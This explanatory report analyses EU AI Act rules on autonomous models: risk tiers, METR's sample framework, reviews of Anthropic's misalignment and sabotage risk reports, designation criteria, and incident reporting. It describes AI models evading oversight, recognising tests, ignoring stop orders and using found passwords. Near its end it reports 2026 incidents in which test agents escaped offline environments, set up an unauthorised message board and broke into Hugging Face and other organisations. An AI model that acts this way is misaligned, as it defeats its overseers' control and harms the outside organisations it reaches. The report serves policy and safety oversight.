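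Signatories must include a safety margin when they compare a model with a tier. The margin allows for improvements in the model after testing, tests that understated its abilities, and safeguards that fail. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one such failure, a gap from May 2025 to April 2026 in the filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. A provider that relied on such a filter would need a second safeguard, or a margin wide enough to cover the filter being completely absent.

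A signatory may continue developing, selling or using a model only if it finds each risk and the overall risk acceptable. Separate risks add up, so if four independent risks each have a 2% chance of happening in a year, the chance that at least one will happen is nearly 8%. If a risk is unacceptable, or foreseeably soon will be, the signatory must act before going ahead. It can hold back, restrict or withdraw the model and add safeguards, and must then repeat the assessment. These rules also cover internal use, which matters because the developer will probably be the first to use its model to automate AI research.

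The signatory explains its decision in a Model Report to the AI Office. The report must state the foreseeable conditions under which the reasoning would no longer hold. For a coding agent, one such condition might be that customers start leaving it unsupervised for more than a day. Giving a model new tools or more computing power can also require an updated report, even without retraining.

### Models similar to one already assessed

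The Code sets lighter requirements for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must have gone through the full assessment, or have been on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025. The provider must also know the reference model in detail and have no reason to think its risks unacceptable. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on the relevant benchmarks and must not create any materially different risk scenario.

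A provider that qualifies can skip the external evaluation before release and does not have to give outside evaluators free access afterwards. It must show the similarity separately for each risk. For example, a new chat model might provide similar information about biological weapons to its predecessor but pose a different risk of loss of control, because the provider has enabled it to operate a computer. Question-and-answer benchmarks would not reveal this difference.

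The Code appears to prevent providers from misusing this route to release a series of slightly stronger models. A reference model from after July 2025 must have completed the full process, and a model that took the lighter route has skipped parts of it. Without this rule, if each of ten successive models had a horizon 5% longer than the last, the tenth model's horizon would be 63% longer than the original reference model's. If a reference model loses its status, the provider has six months to find another or complete the parts of the process it skipped.

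### METR's sample framework

The Code leaves the choice of tiers to providers. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what a set could look like, written from the point of view of an imaginary developer. These are some of the tiers in the November 2025 version:

| Risk | When a model reaches the tier |
|---|---|
| Cyber offence, tier 1 | It can solve, with 50% reliability, attack challenges that take a median expert eight hours |
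| Cyber offence, tier 2 | It can do the same with 40-hour challenges |
| AI research | It can complete, with 50% reliability, machine-learning projects that take experts at least 40 hours, or speeds up AI development as much as doubling every researcher's speed would |
| Sabotage | Its 80% horizon exceeds eight hours on software tasks that require a lot of background knowledge, or it shows another warning sign |

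The sabotage tier concerns a model that could undermine its own developer's security or safety research. Its threshold uses an 80% success rate, which makes it harder to reach than the same time horizon at 50%. For a model with a slope of 0.6, as in the earlier invented example, an 80% horizon of eight hours corresponds to a 50% horizon of about 40 hours.

The other warning signs include superhuman ability at cyberattacks or persuasion, and training that gave the model an incentive to hide information in its reasoning. A model also reaches the tier if there is evidence that time horizons no longer predict what it can do alone. Without this rule, a model could stay below a threshold simply because the provider's tests had stopped working.

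Each tier comes with safeguards. Before using a model at the AI research tier internally, the developer must write a safety case, a structured argument that the model will not sabotage the company or unsafely accelerate AI progress. A governance board and an outside organisation should approve the safety case. At the sabotage tier, the developer must also monitor the model's reasoning automatically, give agents only the permissions they need and keep people in charge of high-stakes decisions.

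In August 2025, METR set the threshold for the AI research tier at eight hours. Three months later it raised the threshold to 40 hours and asked for stronger protection against model theft. Leading models may since have passed that threshold too, at least on work that a program can check. METR (2026) reported in June that agents could recreate complex programs that would take people weeks to write. A provider that copied the sample now would probably need to add a tier above the 40-hour one. METR does not consider the sample to be state of the art or believe that it reduces risks to acceptable levels, so copying it would be weak evidence of compliance.

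### How three developers set their thresholds

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all have capability thresholds for AI research. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two. A model reaches the "High" threshold when its effect, compared with 2024, is like giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. The "Critical" threshold covers fully automated AI research. OpenAI put long-range autonomy, self-replication, deliberate underperformance and the undermining of safeguards on a separate list of topics to study, without thresholds.

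Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has levels for models that greatly accelerate or automate AI research. In February 2025, the company added exploratory levels for "instrumental reasoning". These levels depend on whether a model understands its situation and can evade oversight well enough to undermine human control. They are close to the Code's concern with planning and goal pursuit, but they measure a model's ability to resist control, not its tendency to do so.

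In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic bases its rating of misalignment risk on eight claims. It claims, for example, that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from some of the remaining problems. The rating therefore draws on capabilities, propensities and safeguards rather than a single threshold, and no test score would automatically change it.

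| Framework | Autonomy | Planning | Goal pursuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Capability threshold for AI research | Under study as part of long-range autonomy | Related behaviour under study, no threshold |
| Google DeepMind | Capability threshold for AI research | Part of instrumental reasoning, a capability | Capability to undermine control |
| Anthropic | Capability threshold for AI research | No separate threshold | Judgement based on several kinds of evidence |
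| METR's sample | Capability threshold in hours | Measured indirectly through long tasks | Capability to sabotage, plus warning signs |

None of these thresholds is a rate of misbehaviour, such as the share of stop orders a model ignores. That is understandable, because such a rate depends heavily on the situations the tester chose. But a judgement can be hard for outsiders to check. For example, Anthropic considers severe and pervasive hidden misalignment "very unlikely" based on four arguments, each of which it says makes this only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Combining the arguments is reasonable if they can fail independently. If two independent checks each miss 20% of misaligned models, only 4% get past both. But if both checks miss the same models because those models recognise tests, 20% still get past.

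Anthropic also made the clearest change of 2026. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays criticism from Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, that version 3 of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it could not give enough assurance about risk. Calvin also objected that Anthropic had added a weaker "frontier compliance framework" with no binding rules on internal use. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended both changes as necessary for flexibility. The company then revised its threshold for automated AI research between its February and August risk reports.

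Anthropic has signed the Code, so it must still hold a model back if it finds the risk unacceptable. But Anthropic also decides what counts as acceptable, so the loss of a fixed promise to stop matters more. Companies revise these documents often, so an assessor should use the version that applied when the provider made its decision.

### A model just below a threshold

The Code requires signatories to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached. Under METR's August template, they would state their assumptions and give 10th, 50th and 90th percentile dates rather than a single date, which would not be enough.

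A provider has a tier that begins at a 50% horizon of 40 hours. Its newest model measures 30 hours, with a 95% interval of 15 to 80, and horizons have been doubling every four months. The central forecast is:

months to the tier = 4 × log₂(40 / 30) ≈ 1.7

If the true horizon is 15 hours, it will reach the tier in about 5.7 months. If it is 80 hours, the model is already at twice the threshold. Changing the doubling time from four months to seven moves the central forecast only from 1.7 months to 2.9. The provider would therefore learn more from better measurements of its current model than from a better estimate of the trend.

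A model becomes more capable only when someone changes it or its tools, so the forecast is about the provider's next version. European Commission guidelines that METR quotes treat later versions from the same initial training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, so a routine update could take the model over the threshold.

Even the current version may have crossed the 40-hour threshold. If the uncertainty above 30 hours follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 28% chance that the true horizon exceeds 40 hours. Whether the provider treats the tier as reached depends on the provider's safety margin.

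| Rule | Horizon used | Tier reached? |
|---|---|---|
| Central estimate alone | 30 hours | No |
| Central estimate plus 20% | 36 hours | No |
| Central estimate plus 50% | 45 hours | Yes |
| Top of the interval | 80 hours | Yes |

The decision changes at a margin of one-third. The provider can base its margin on how accurate its past estimates were, since the Code mentions the historical accuracy of similar assessments. If better scaffolds later raised its last three estimates by 25%, 40% and 60%, a margin of 20% would have been too small every time. Using the top of the interval is the most cautious rule. It also gives the provider a reason to pay for additional long test tasks, because a narrower interval could keep the model below the threshold.

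The provider also has to allow time to build safeguards. If building them takes three months, the provider should start when the horizon reaches 40 / 2^(3/4), or about 24 hours. At 30 hours, the provider is already late, even if the central estimate is exactly right.

Evidence about a model's propensities affects what the provider should do next. Suppose the model obeyed all 1,000 stop orders in its tests, including vague ones and ones given late in long runs, and showed little sign of recognising that it was being tested. The provider could then be 95% confident that the model disobeys less than about 0.3% of stop orders in those situations. It could reasonably treat the tier as reached, put the required safeguards in place and release the model. If some safeguards were not ready, it could first release a version that stops for human approval every hour.

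Now suppose the model ignored 20 of the 1,000 orders and often used passwords it had found. Its horizon would be the same, but safeguards that depend on its cooperation would be much less reliable. The provider should hold back the agent, retrain it and test it again. Meanwhile, the provider might be able to sell a chat version without computer access. It should not release the model's weights for download, because customers could then add tools and remove approval steps themselves.

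### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's risk reports, several of which METR has reviewed, show how providers make such decisions in practice. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) judged the risk of misaligned autonomous actions leading to a later catastrophe to be very low but not negligible. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was low, partly because the models' capabilities were limited. The following March, METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. Its main objection was that the model's ability to recognise tests might weaken the evidence of good behaviour.

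METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion that automated research posed a very low risk of catastrophe. Most of the autonomy tests had saturated, so the finding about capabilities rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. People who use a model every day know a lot about it, but 16 colleagues may share blind spots, and they all work for the company being assessed.

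Anthropic's August report rated misalignment risk as "low". In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that rating for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

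METR's review was fairly lightweight and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions during Anthropic's review. The criticism is therefore credible as a judgement of Anthropic's written argument, but it cannot show whether Anthropic left out better evidence.

The argument that a model is safe because its capabilities are limited gets weaker with each new model. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a model can carry out a catastrophic act of sabotage, a 5% chance that it would try if it could, and a 20% chance that the safeguards would fail to stop it. The combined risk is 0.02%, or one in 5,000. If the next model has an 80% chance of being able to do it and nothing else changes, the risk rises to 0.8%, or one in 125. To return to the original level, the developer could cut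 the chance of an attempt to 0.5% and the chance that the safeguards fail to 5%. It would also need good enough evidence for those lower figures, and Jurkovic and colleagues did not find such evidence in the report.

The capability argument may already be weakening. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic was less confident in its rating of this risk than before because its best task-based tests had saturated. A provider whose safety argument depends on limited capabilities should therefore specify the capability level at which the argument no longer holds, and start collecting other evidence well before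 its models reach that level.

### Whether providers should set their own tiers

The main argument for letting providers set tiers is that they know their models best and can respond quickly when a measure stops working. Laws change slowly, as the Act's unchanged computing threshold shows. If lawmakers had adopted METR's original eight-hour tier for AI research in August 2025, every leading model would probably have passed it by now, and the tier would no longer distinguish between them. Providers can also try different measures while nobody knows which is best.

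Amodei makes a related case for flexibility. Anthropic's strategy is to stay among the leading developers and raise standards by example. A binding promise to stop at a badly chosen threshold could make it fall behind without stopping less careful competitors. This is a serious argument, but any provider could use it to justify relaxing a threshold just as its model gets close, when the threshold is supposed to matter.

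Providers also have a financial interest in finding their own risks acceptable. The Code requires them to justify their tiers, and the Commission can intervene, but outsiders can't easily compare one company's "low" with another's. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that companies do not make structured, standardised claims that others could verify or falsify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. It is also hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to do well on alignment benchmarks.

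Cotra's criticism applies to regulators too, because the Commission could not choose a reliable number if nobody has settled how to measure the risk. But it could require every provider to report the same basic measurements, such as how often a model completes a common set of long tasks and how often it obeys a common set of stop orders, and let each provider explain its own tiers. Outsiders could then see whether two providers with similar results had reached different decisions.

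METR considers regular assessments of a whole company a more promising way to assess misalignment risk than assessing each model at release. A company may use a model internally for months before selling it, and much of the risk depends on the company's monitoring and security. The public might still learn little from such assessments if companies redacted as much as Anthropic did when METR assessed its AI research.

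The Code requires a provider that changes its framework to record how and why. A provider that changes a tier's threshold should also report its current model's result under both the old and new thresholds, so that readers can judge whether it corrected a poor threshold or avoided an inconvenient one. For example, a model that could complete 20-hour machine-learning projects half the time would have reached the AI research tier in METR's August 2025 sample, but not in the November version.

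## How the Commission can designate a model because of its autonomy

The Code's tiers and safety margins apply only to models classified as having systemic risk. If a model took less computation to train than the legal threshold, its provider may not have to apply them, even if the model can work alone for days. The European Commission can designate such a model as having systemic risk, and autonomy is one of the criteria it must consider.

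As of early December 2026, the Commission appears not to have designated any model in this way, for autonomy or any other reason. It appears not to have changed the criteria in Annex XIII or the computing threshold, which was still 10^25 operations in the Commission's text of July 2026. With no precedent, a provider has to use the law and a few published proposals to work out how a designation might proceed.

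### The procedure

The Commission can start the designation process on its own initiative, for example after running its own tests or receiving a complaint from a company that builds on the model. Under Article 90, the scientific panel can also issue a qualified alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk class.

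*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the panel's rules. The panel has at most 60 experts, who must be independent of AI providers. More than half of its members must support an alert, which means at least 31 votes on a full panel. When the experts need information that only the provider has, the member leading the work can ask the AI Office to obtain it if a third of the panel agrees. The AI Office can refuse requests it considers unnecessary or disproportionate.

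The AI Office has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to decide whether to act. It can request information, evaluate the model, ask the provider to take measures or close the alert. The power to designate comes separately from Article 52, which sets no deadline, so an alert could lead to questions within two weeks and to a designation many months later.

A company has a general right under EU law to put its case to the Commission before the Commission makes an adverse decision, and it can ask the EU courts to annul the decision afterwards. It can also ask the Commission to reassess the model. Article 52, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires the request to contain "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the designation, and the provider must wait at least six months before making it. The Commission must take the request into account but does not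 have to reopen the case.

A designation based on autonomy could be out of date after six months. If the time horizons of the best models double every four months, they grow about 2.8 times in six months. A model that matched the best at 40 hours would then be well behind models with a horizon of about 113 hours. Its provider could reasonably argue that the model no longer had equivalent capabilities.

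### Why training computation can miss an autonomous model

Consider an invented model called Heron, which has 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Its developer trained it on 4.8 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter per token:

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (4.8 × 10^12) ≈ 5.8 × 10^24 operations

A stronger model with a trillion parameters generated 100 billion tokens of the training text, as worked examples of long computer tasks. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so this added about 2 × 10^23 operations. Heron's total is therefore about 6 × 10^24, or 60% of the threshold.

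Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Under Recital 111, the computation used to generate synthetic data counts towards a model's total, but the recital does not mention the computation used to train the stronger model. Heron may therefore have acquired skills that took 10^26 operations to develop, even though its own total includes only a small part of that computation.

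Training also becomes more efficient. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) points out that a model's ability can depend greatly on the quality of its training data, which a count of operations does not capture. Suppose better data and methods cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year. A model that would once have taken 3 × 10^25 operations to train would take 10^25 a year later and about 3 × 10^24 the year after. The last version would be as capable as the first, but the legal presumption that it belongs in the class would no longer apply.

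The threshold also leaves out the computing power a model uses after release. An agent with little computing power may try one approach and stop, while the same agent with 100 times as much can try several, check the results and start again. This matters more for long tasks than for short questions, so training computation is a particularly weak guide to autonomy.

The threshold can also include models that are no longer among the most advanced, as the chairs who led the drafting of the Code warned. The legal standard for high-impact capabilities rises with the state of the art, but the threshold stays at 10^25 operations until the Commission changes it. A provider that used 2 × 10^25 operations to train a mediocre chat model would have to notify the Commission. It could argue in its notification that the model, exceptionally, does not present systemic risks, but the Commission could reject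 the argument.

Changing the threshold cannot solve both problems. Raising it would exempt the mediocre chat model but leave Heron even further below it, while lowering it enough to include Heron would also include many weaker models. The Commission therefore needs direct evidence of what models can do.

### A benchmark score for high-impact capabilities

In October 2025, the Joint Research Centre published six studies by outside experts on how to classify general-purpose models. The European Commission (2025) says the studies informed its guidelines for providers, but they express their authors' views and do not bind the Commission. Four of them are relevant to autonomy.

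Hobbhahn and colleagues propose combining a model's results on several benchmarks into one score:

1. The regulator collects the benchmark scores of many models, from weak to very strong.
2. It standardises each benchmark by subtracting the average score and dividing by a measure of how widely the scores vary.
3. It uses principal component analysis, a statistical method, to find the weighted combination of benchmarks that captures most of the variation between models. The study interprets this combination as general capability.
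4. It applies the same weights to a new model's results.
5. It compares the total with that of a reference model, which the regulator chooses as the borderline case.

The study's example uses more than 30 models and four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice exam questions), GPQA-diamond (difficult science questions), MATH-level-5 (competition mathematics) and HumanEval (short programming problems). Heron's training concentrated on computer work, so suppose it does well on the programming benchmark and less well on the others.

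| Benchmark | Weight | Heron's result | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 2.60 | 64% | 1.66 |
| GPQA-diamond | 3.27 | 48% | 1.57 |
| MATH-level-5 | 2.30 | 58% | 1.33 |
| HumanEval | 1.98 | 92% | 1.82 |

The contributions add up to about 6.39. Subtracting the formula's constant of 5.25 gives Heron a score of 1.14, above the 0.99 of OpenAI's GPT-4o, the study's illustrative reference model. But GPT-4o is now far behind the best models. A reference model that got 95% on every benchmark would score 4.39, far above Heron. The outcome therefore depends largely on the choice of reference model, which is why Hobbhahn and colleagues leave that choice to the authorities and recommend updating the reference model every six months.

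None of the four benchmarks is an agent task. The study's full list does include two agent benchmarks. One is part of SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent repairs faults in real software, and the other is a reduced version of MLE-bench, which covers machine-learning engineering. Hobbhahn and colleagues think the list should contain at least one agent benchmark and probably several, but their worked formula leaves out these two, and their proposed screening process runs them last to save money.

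In that process, a model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro drops out at the first step. Heron scores 64%, so its assessment would end before it attempted any agent task, even though its overall score is higher than GPT-4o's. The cut-offs are only illustrative, but any process that starts with exam questions can miss a model whose ability to act is ahead of its academic knowledge.

Adding agent tasks to the formula would only partly help. The method gives most weight to benchmarks whose scores are correlated, so an unusual strength in long tasks could have little effect on the total. The Commission would do better to report agent results separately when it assesses autonomy.

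### Safety tests, reach and generality

*The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) proposes a framework with two triggers for further testing, general capability and harmful tendencies. All models would first take inexpensive capability tests and efficient tests for manipulation and loss of control. A model with a low capability score would normally avoid further testing only if it raised no red flags. Heron could therefore fail the exam questions and still need further testing if it raised a red flag.

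Vanschoren's main example of a loss-of-control benchmark is METR's time horizon, which is useful for designation but measures a capability rather than a harmful tendency. The study leaves it to a group of experts to decide what should count as a red flag, so it provides no autonomy threshold that the Commission could adopt.

The annex also includes a model's reach. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) defines this as the number of people who interact with a model directly. Large providers would report how many users each model had every month through chat and programming interfaces. The study mainly concerns biases that influence public opinion when millions of people use the same model, and counting people makes sense for that purpose.

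User counts are much less informative about agents. A company that runs 1,000 copies of Heron overnight might count as one user, and the people whose applications or invoices the agents process would not count at all. Röttger and colleagues prefer counting users to counting requests because one user can make many requests, but with agents the Commission would want to know how many requests each user makes. It could ask providers for the number of agent runs and their typical length as well as the number of users.

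The generality framework concerns an earlier legal question, whether a model is general-purpose at all. Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, start from 14 abilities, including planning and acting, and reduce them to four for testing:

- attention and search;
- comprehension and expression;
- conceptualisation, learning and abstraction;
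- quantitative and logical reasoning.

The four do not include planning and acting, though Burden and colleagues accept that a different selection could be defensible. A high score under this framework would help show that Heron is general-purpose but would be little evidence of how autonomous it is.

### Applying Annex XIII to the invented model

Suppose a model called Heron completes half of a set of tasks that take skilled people 40 hours, the same share as the leading models. It has 3,000 registered business users in the EU and 400,000 registered end-users. The Commission "shall take into account" every criterion in Annex XIII, according to the text published by Prighter, but the annex does not weight them.

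| Criterion | Argument for designation | Argument against |
|---|---|---|
| (a) 200 billion parameters | Far above the one billion that recital 98 treats as a sign of generality | A larger model can be less capable |
| (b) 4.8 trillion tokens of data | The data include expert examples from a stronger model | The quantity alone is unremarkable |
| (c) 6 × 10^24 operations | The total leaves out the stronger model's training | It is 40% below the threshold |
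| (d) Text and images in, text and code out | Code allows the model to operate other software | Many ordinary models can do this |
| (e) Capabilities, autonomy and tools | It matches the best models on long tasks and uses a browser and a command line | It is well behind in science and mathematics |
| (f) 3,000 business users | Each may run many copies | The law presumes a high impact from 10,000 |
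| (g) 400,000 end-users | The count may miss people affected by its work | Much more popular models exist |

Heron's small user base does not rule out designation, because the law requires either equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact, not both. The case therefore depends mainly on criterion (e) and on how much of a leading model's ability Heron has to match.

Heron's provider would argue that "capabilities", in the plural, means broad ability, because if matching the best models in one skill were enough, the Commission could designate a good translation model. The Commission could reply that the second route would add little if it required all the abilities of the leading models, since a model with those abilities would already qualify under the first. Both arguments have force, and the most convincing reading falls between them. It requires the model to match the leading models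 in abilities that are broad enough, and closely enough connected to a systemic risk, to make it comparably dangerous.

On that reading, Heron should probably be in the class if it matches the leading models on many kinds of long task, especially those relevant to cyberattacks or loss of control. Weak results in science would not make it much less able to attack a network. If it matches them only at updating old software, the case for designation is poor, because that specialised skill is little evidence of what else the model could do unsupervised.

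The Commission would also need enough data to show that the models are equal. If Heron completed 10 of 20 tasks, its true success rate could plausibly be from 27% to 73%. If it completed 100 of 200, the range would narrow to about 43% to 57%. The provider could still object that Heron had trained on similar tasks, so the Commission should include new ones.

Under Article 52, as reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*, a provider must notify the Commission when its model has high-impact capabilities, which is the condition for the first route. A model that exceeds the computing threshold is presumed to have them, but a model below the threshold can have them too. If Heron's own test results show that it matches the most advanced models, its provider may have to notify the Commission within two weeks, without waiting for a designation.

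### The case for designating ESM3

Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument about a real model in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*. ESM3 is a family of models that help scientists design proteins, and the concern is that it could also help someone develop a biological weapon. Qureshi and colleagues divide such an attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the pathogen, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier. Their judgements are subjective and based on the model's documentation rather than experiments. Other researchers think current biological tools are unlikely to add much to the real-world risk.

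Qureshi and colleagues argue that the Commission could designate ESM3 even though its training took less than 10^25 operations. They point out that Annex XIII mentions biological sequences as a type of input and output, and that ESM3 is among the most advanced models for designing proteins.

The Commission can designate only general-purpose models. Under its guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate language, or can generate images or video from text. ESM3 works with proteins and does not communicate in human language. Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the Act does not meaningfully regulate it at present. They suggest that the Commission read "generality" more broadly or revise its guidelines, which are not binding. Lawmakers could also amend the Act to let the Commission designate specialised models.

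The paper also gives a computing figure of 1.07 × 10^24 operations for the smallest version of ESM3, which has 1.4 billion parameters and 771 billion tokens of training data. At six operations per parameter per token, one pass through the data would take only about 6.5 × 10^21 operations, so the larger figure probably belongs to the version with 98 billion parameters. If so, the small version, which anyone can download, may not meet even the 10^23 criterion for a general-purpose model.

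Heron would meet this requirement easily, because it writes text and code and can do many different jobs. A highly autonomous model that controlled factory robots without using language might fail it, as ESM3 does. Anyone proposing to designate a model for its autonomy must therefore first show that the model is general-purpose, and then that its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the leading models.

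### Whether autonomy from a scaffold belongs to the model

Heron can open a browser or run a command only through a scaffold. The hardest legal question is whether the resulting autonomy belongs to Heron, which the Commission can designate, or to the system around it.

*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviews academic papers and more than 80 regulatory and technical documents, then strictly distinguishes models from systems. For today's AI, it defines a model as trained parameters and an architecture. A system consists of one or more models, an interface and whatever connects them. The paper states that "the capacity to act resides in the system, not in the model".

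This distinction helps to allocate responsibility. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chat application, of producing obscene material. The court held them at fault, rather than the developer of the underlying model, because components they had added brought out the behaviour. Similarly, a company that builds an unusually powerful scaffold should not be able to pass all the responsibility for it to the model's provider.

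However, applying the strict definition literally to Annex XIII would leave almost nothing to assess under the autonomy criterion. The annex refers to the model's autonomy and the tools it has access to, and a model defined as only its parameters has neither. Courts usually avoid interpretations that make part of a law pointless. Sun and colleagues were defining terms, not interpreting the annex, so their distinction does not rule out considering what a model can do inside a system.

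Burden and colleagues argue more broadly that an assessor should look at how tools and interfaces affect a model's abilities. They compare a language model without a proper interface to an "inert matrix", because nobody can give it instructions. But they leave it to policymakers to decide which components an assessment should include.

The European Commission's published answer on agents also points towards the broader view, because it treats autonomy and tool use, which can be decisive in a designation, as properties of the model itself. The answer does not explain how to separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's. The Commission has invited bids for technical work on evaluating the safety and security of agents, which may help to fill this gap.

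Gardhouse and colleagues point to a practical limit on the broader view, which is that model providers cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only when someone else uses a model with particular tools in a particular setting. It would be unfair to hold Heron's provider responsible for every scaffold someone might invent. Christoph Winter, director of the Institute for Law & AI and editor of a legal commentary on these rules, says that many of the most important provisions on general-purpose AI allow "more than one reasonable interpretation". This is likely to be one of them until a court decides.

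In the meantime, the Commission could separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's by testing different models with the same scaffolds. For example, it could run Heron and an older model on the same 40-hour tasks, first with an ordinary scaffold that any competent customer could build and then with a specialised one.

| Heron, ordinary to specialised | Older model, ordinary to specialised | Main source of the autonomy |
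|---|---|---|
| 48% to 54% | 10% to 15% | Heron |
| 10% to 50% | 10% to 48% | The specialised scaffold |
| 10% to 50% | 10% to 12% | Heron, but it needs the specialised scaffold |

If Heron does well with an ordinary scaffold, the Commission can reasonably attribute the autonomy to the model. If Heron and the older model improve almost equally with the specialised scaffold, designating Heron would not address the cause, since customers could switch to the older model and get nearly the same result. The rules for AI systems would deal with that scaffold better.

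The last row is the most difficult. The specialised scaffold brings out an ability that the older model lacks, so it makes sense to attribute that ability to Heron. Whether this ability should lead to designation depends on who can use the scaffold. If one company keeps it secret and uses it only for its own accounts, the risk may be too limited to count as systemic. If the company publishes it, thousands of customers could give Heron the same autonomy within days. The Commission would then have a much stronger case for designation, although Heron had not changed.

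## Responding when a model acts outside its limits

Designation and risk tiers address harm a model might do, but the Act and the Code also have rules for responding after something has gone wrong. In 2026, models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were testing got into the computer systems of outside organisations. These cases were the first serious test of the reporting rules and of the European Commission's power to enforce them.

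### What a provider must do

Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures. Under Article 3(49), an incident is serious only if it leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights.

The Code sets deadlines in days. They run from the moment a signatory becomes aware that its model was involved.

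| What the incident led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

The signatory must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The deadlines depend on when the signatory learns of the incident, so a signatory that rarely examines its test logs can report an incident months after it happened without missing a deadline.

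The Code's list has a separate row for cybersecurity breaches, which Article 3(49) does not mention. If an agent copies a few hundred records from a small company, the damage may fall short of "serious harm to property". A signatory would therefore have a clearer duty to report the breach than a provider that had not signed the Code.

The Code also covers near misses, which are events that could have become serious incidents. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, points out that the Act never mentions near misses. Signatories don't have to report each near miss, but they must consider them when identifying risks. If near misses suggest that a risk is no longer acceptable, the signatory must reassess its whole framework. Near misses can also be grounds for updating a Model Report.

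Suppose a provider's loss-of-control scenario assumed that an agent would get onto the internet in one of every 10,000 test runs, but the provider finds from its logs that the agent did so in five of every 10,000. If the other steps are as likely as before, the scenario is now five times as probable. The risk, which the provider had accepted, may no longer be acceptable, even though nobody has been harmed. In that case, the provider would have to add safeguards or hold the model back before continuing.

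### What the AI Office can do

*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) lists four articles that give the Commission its powers, which the AI Office uses on its behalf.

| Article | Power | Use after an incident |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information | To establish what happened |
| 92 | Evaluate the model and demand access to it | To see whether the behaviour recurs |
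| 93 | Require compliance or mitigation, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | To reduce the remaining risk |
| 101 | Impose fines | To penalise breaches |

Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million limit applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. The Commission can also fine a provider for giving misleading or incomplete answers, or for refusing access to a model. Before ordering measures under Article 93, it normally holds a structured dialogue, in which the provider can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. It also reserves the right to interview company staff and has launched a tool for whistleblowers, as Fortune (2026) reports.

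Restricting a model might mean switching off its agent features in the EU. Withdrawal stops further supply, and a recall also covers customers who already have the model. A recall could work well for a model that runs on its provider's servers, but nobody can retrieve every copy of a model that people have downloaded.

### The 2026 cases

| Provider | Systems reached | When | Main explanation the evidence supports |
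|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | RubyGems | May | Harmful means to a harmless goal |
| OpenAI | Hugging Face and OpenAI's own network | July | Persistent pursuit of a test score by a group of agents |
| Anthropic | Three organisations | From April | A faulty test boundary, plus persistence in one model |
| Google | Three companies | May | A faulty test boundary |

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents were doing very hard cybersecurity exercises in an environment that was supposed to be offline. While looking for answers, they got onto the internet, set up an unauthorised message board and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, though GPT-5.6 Sol agents also took part.

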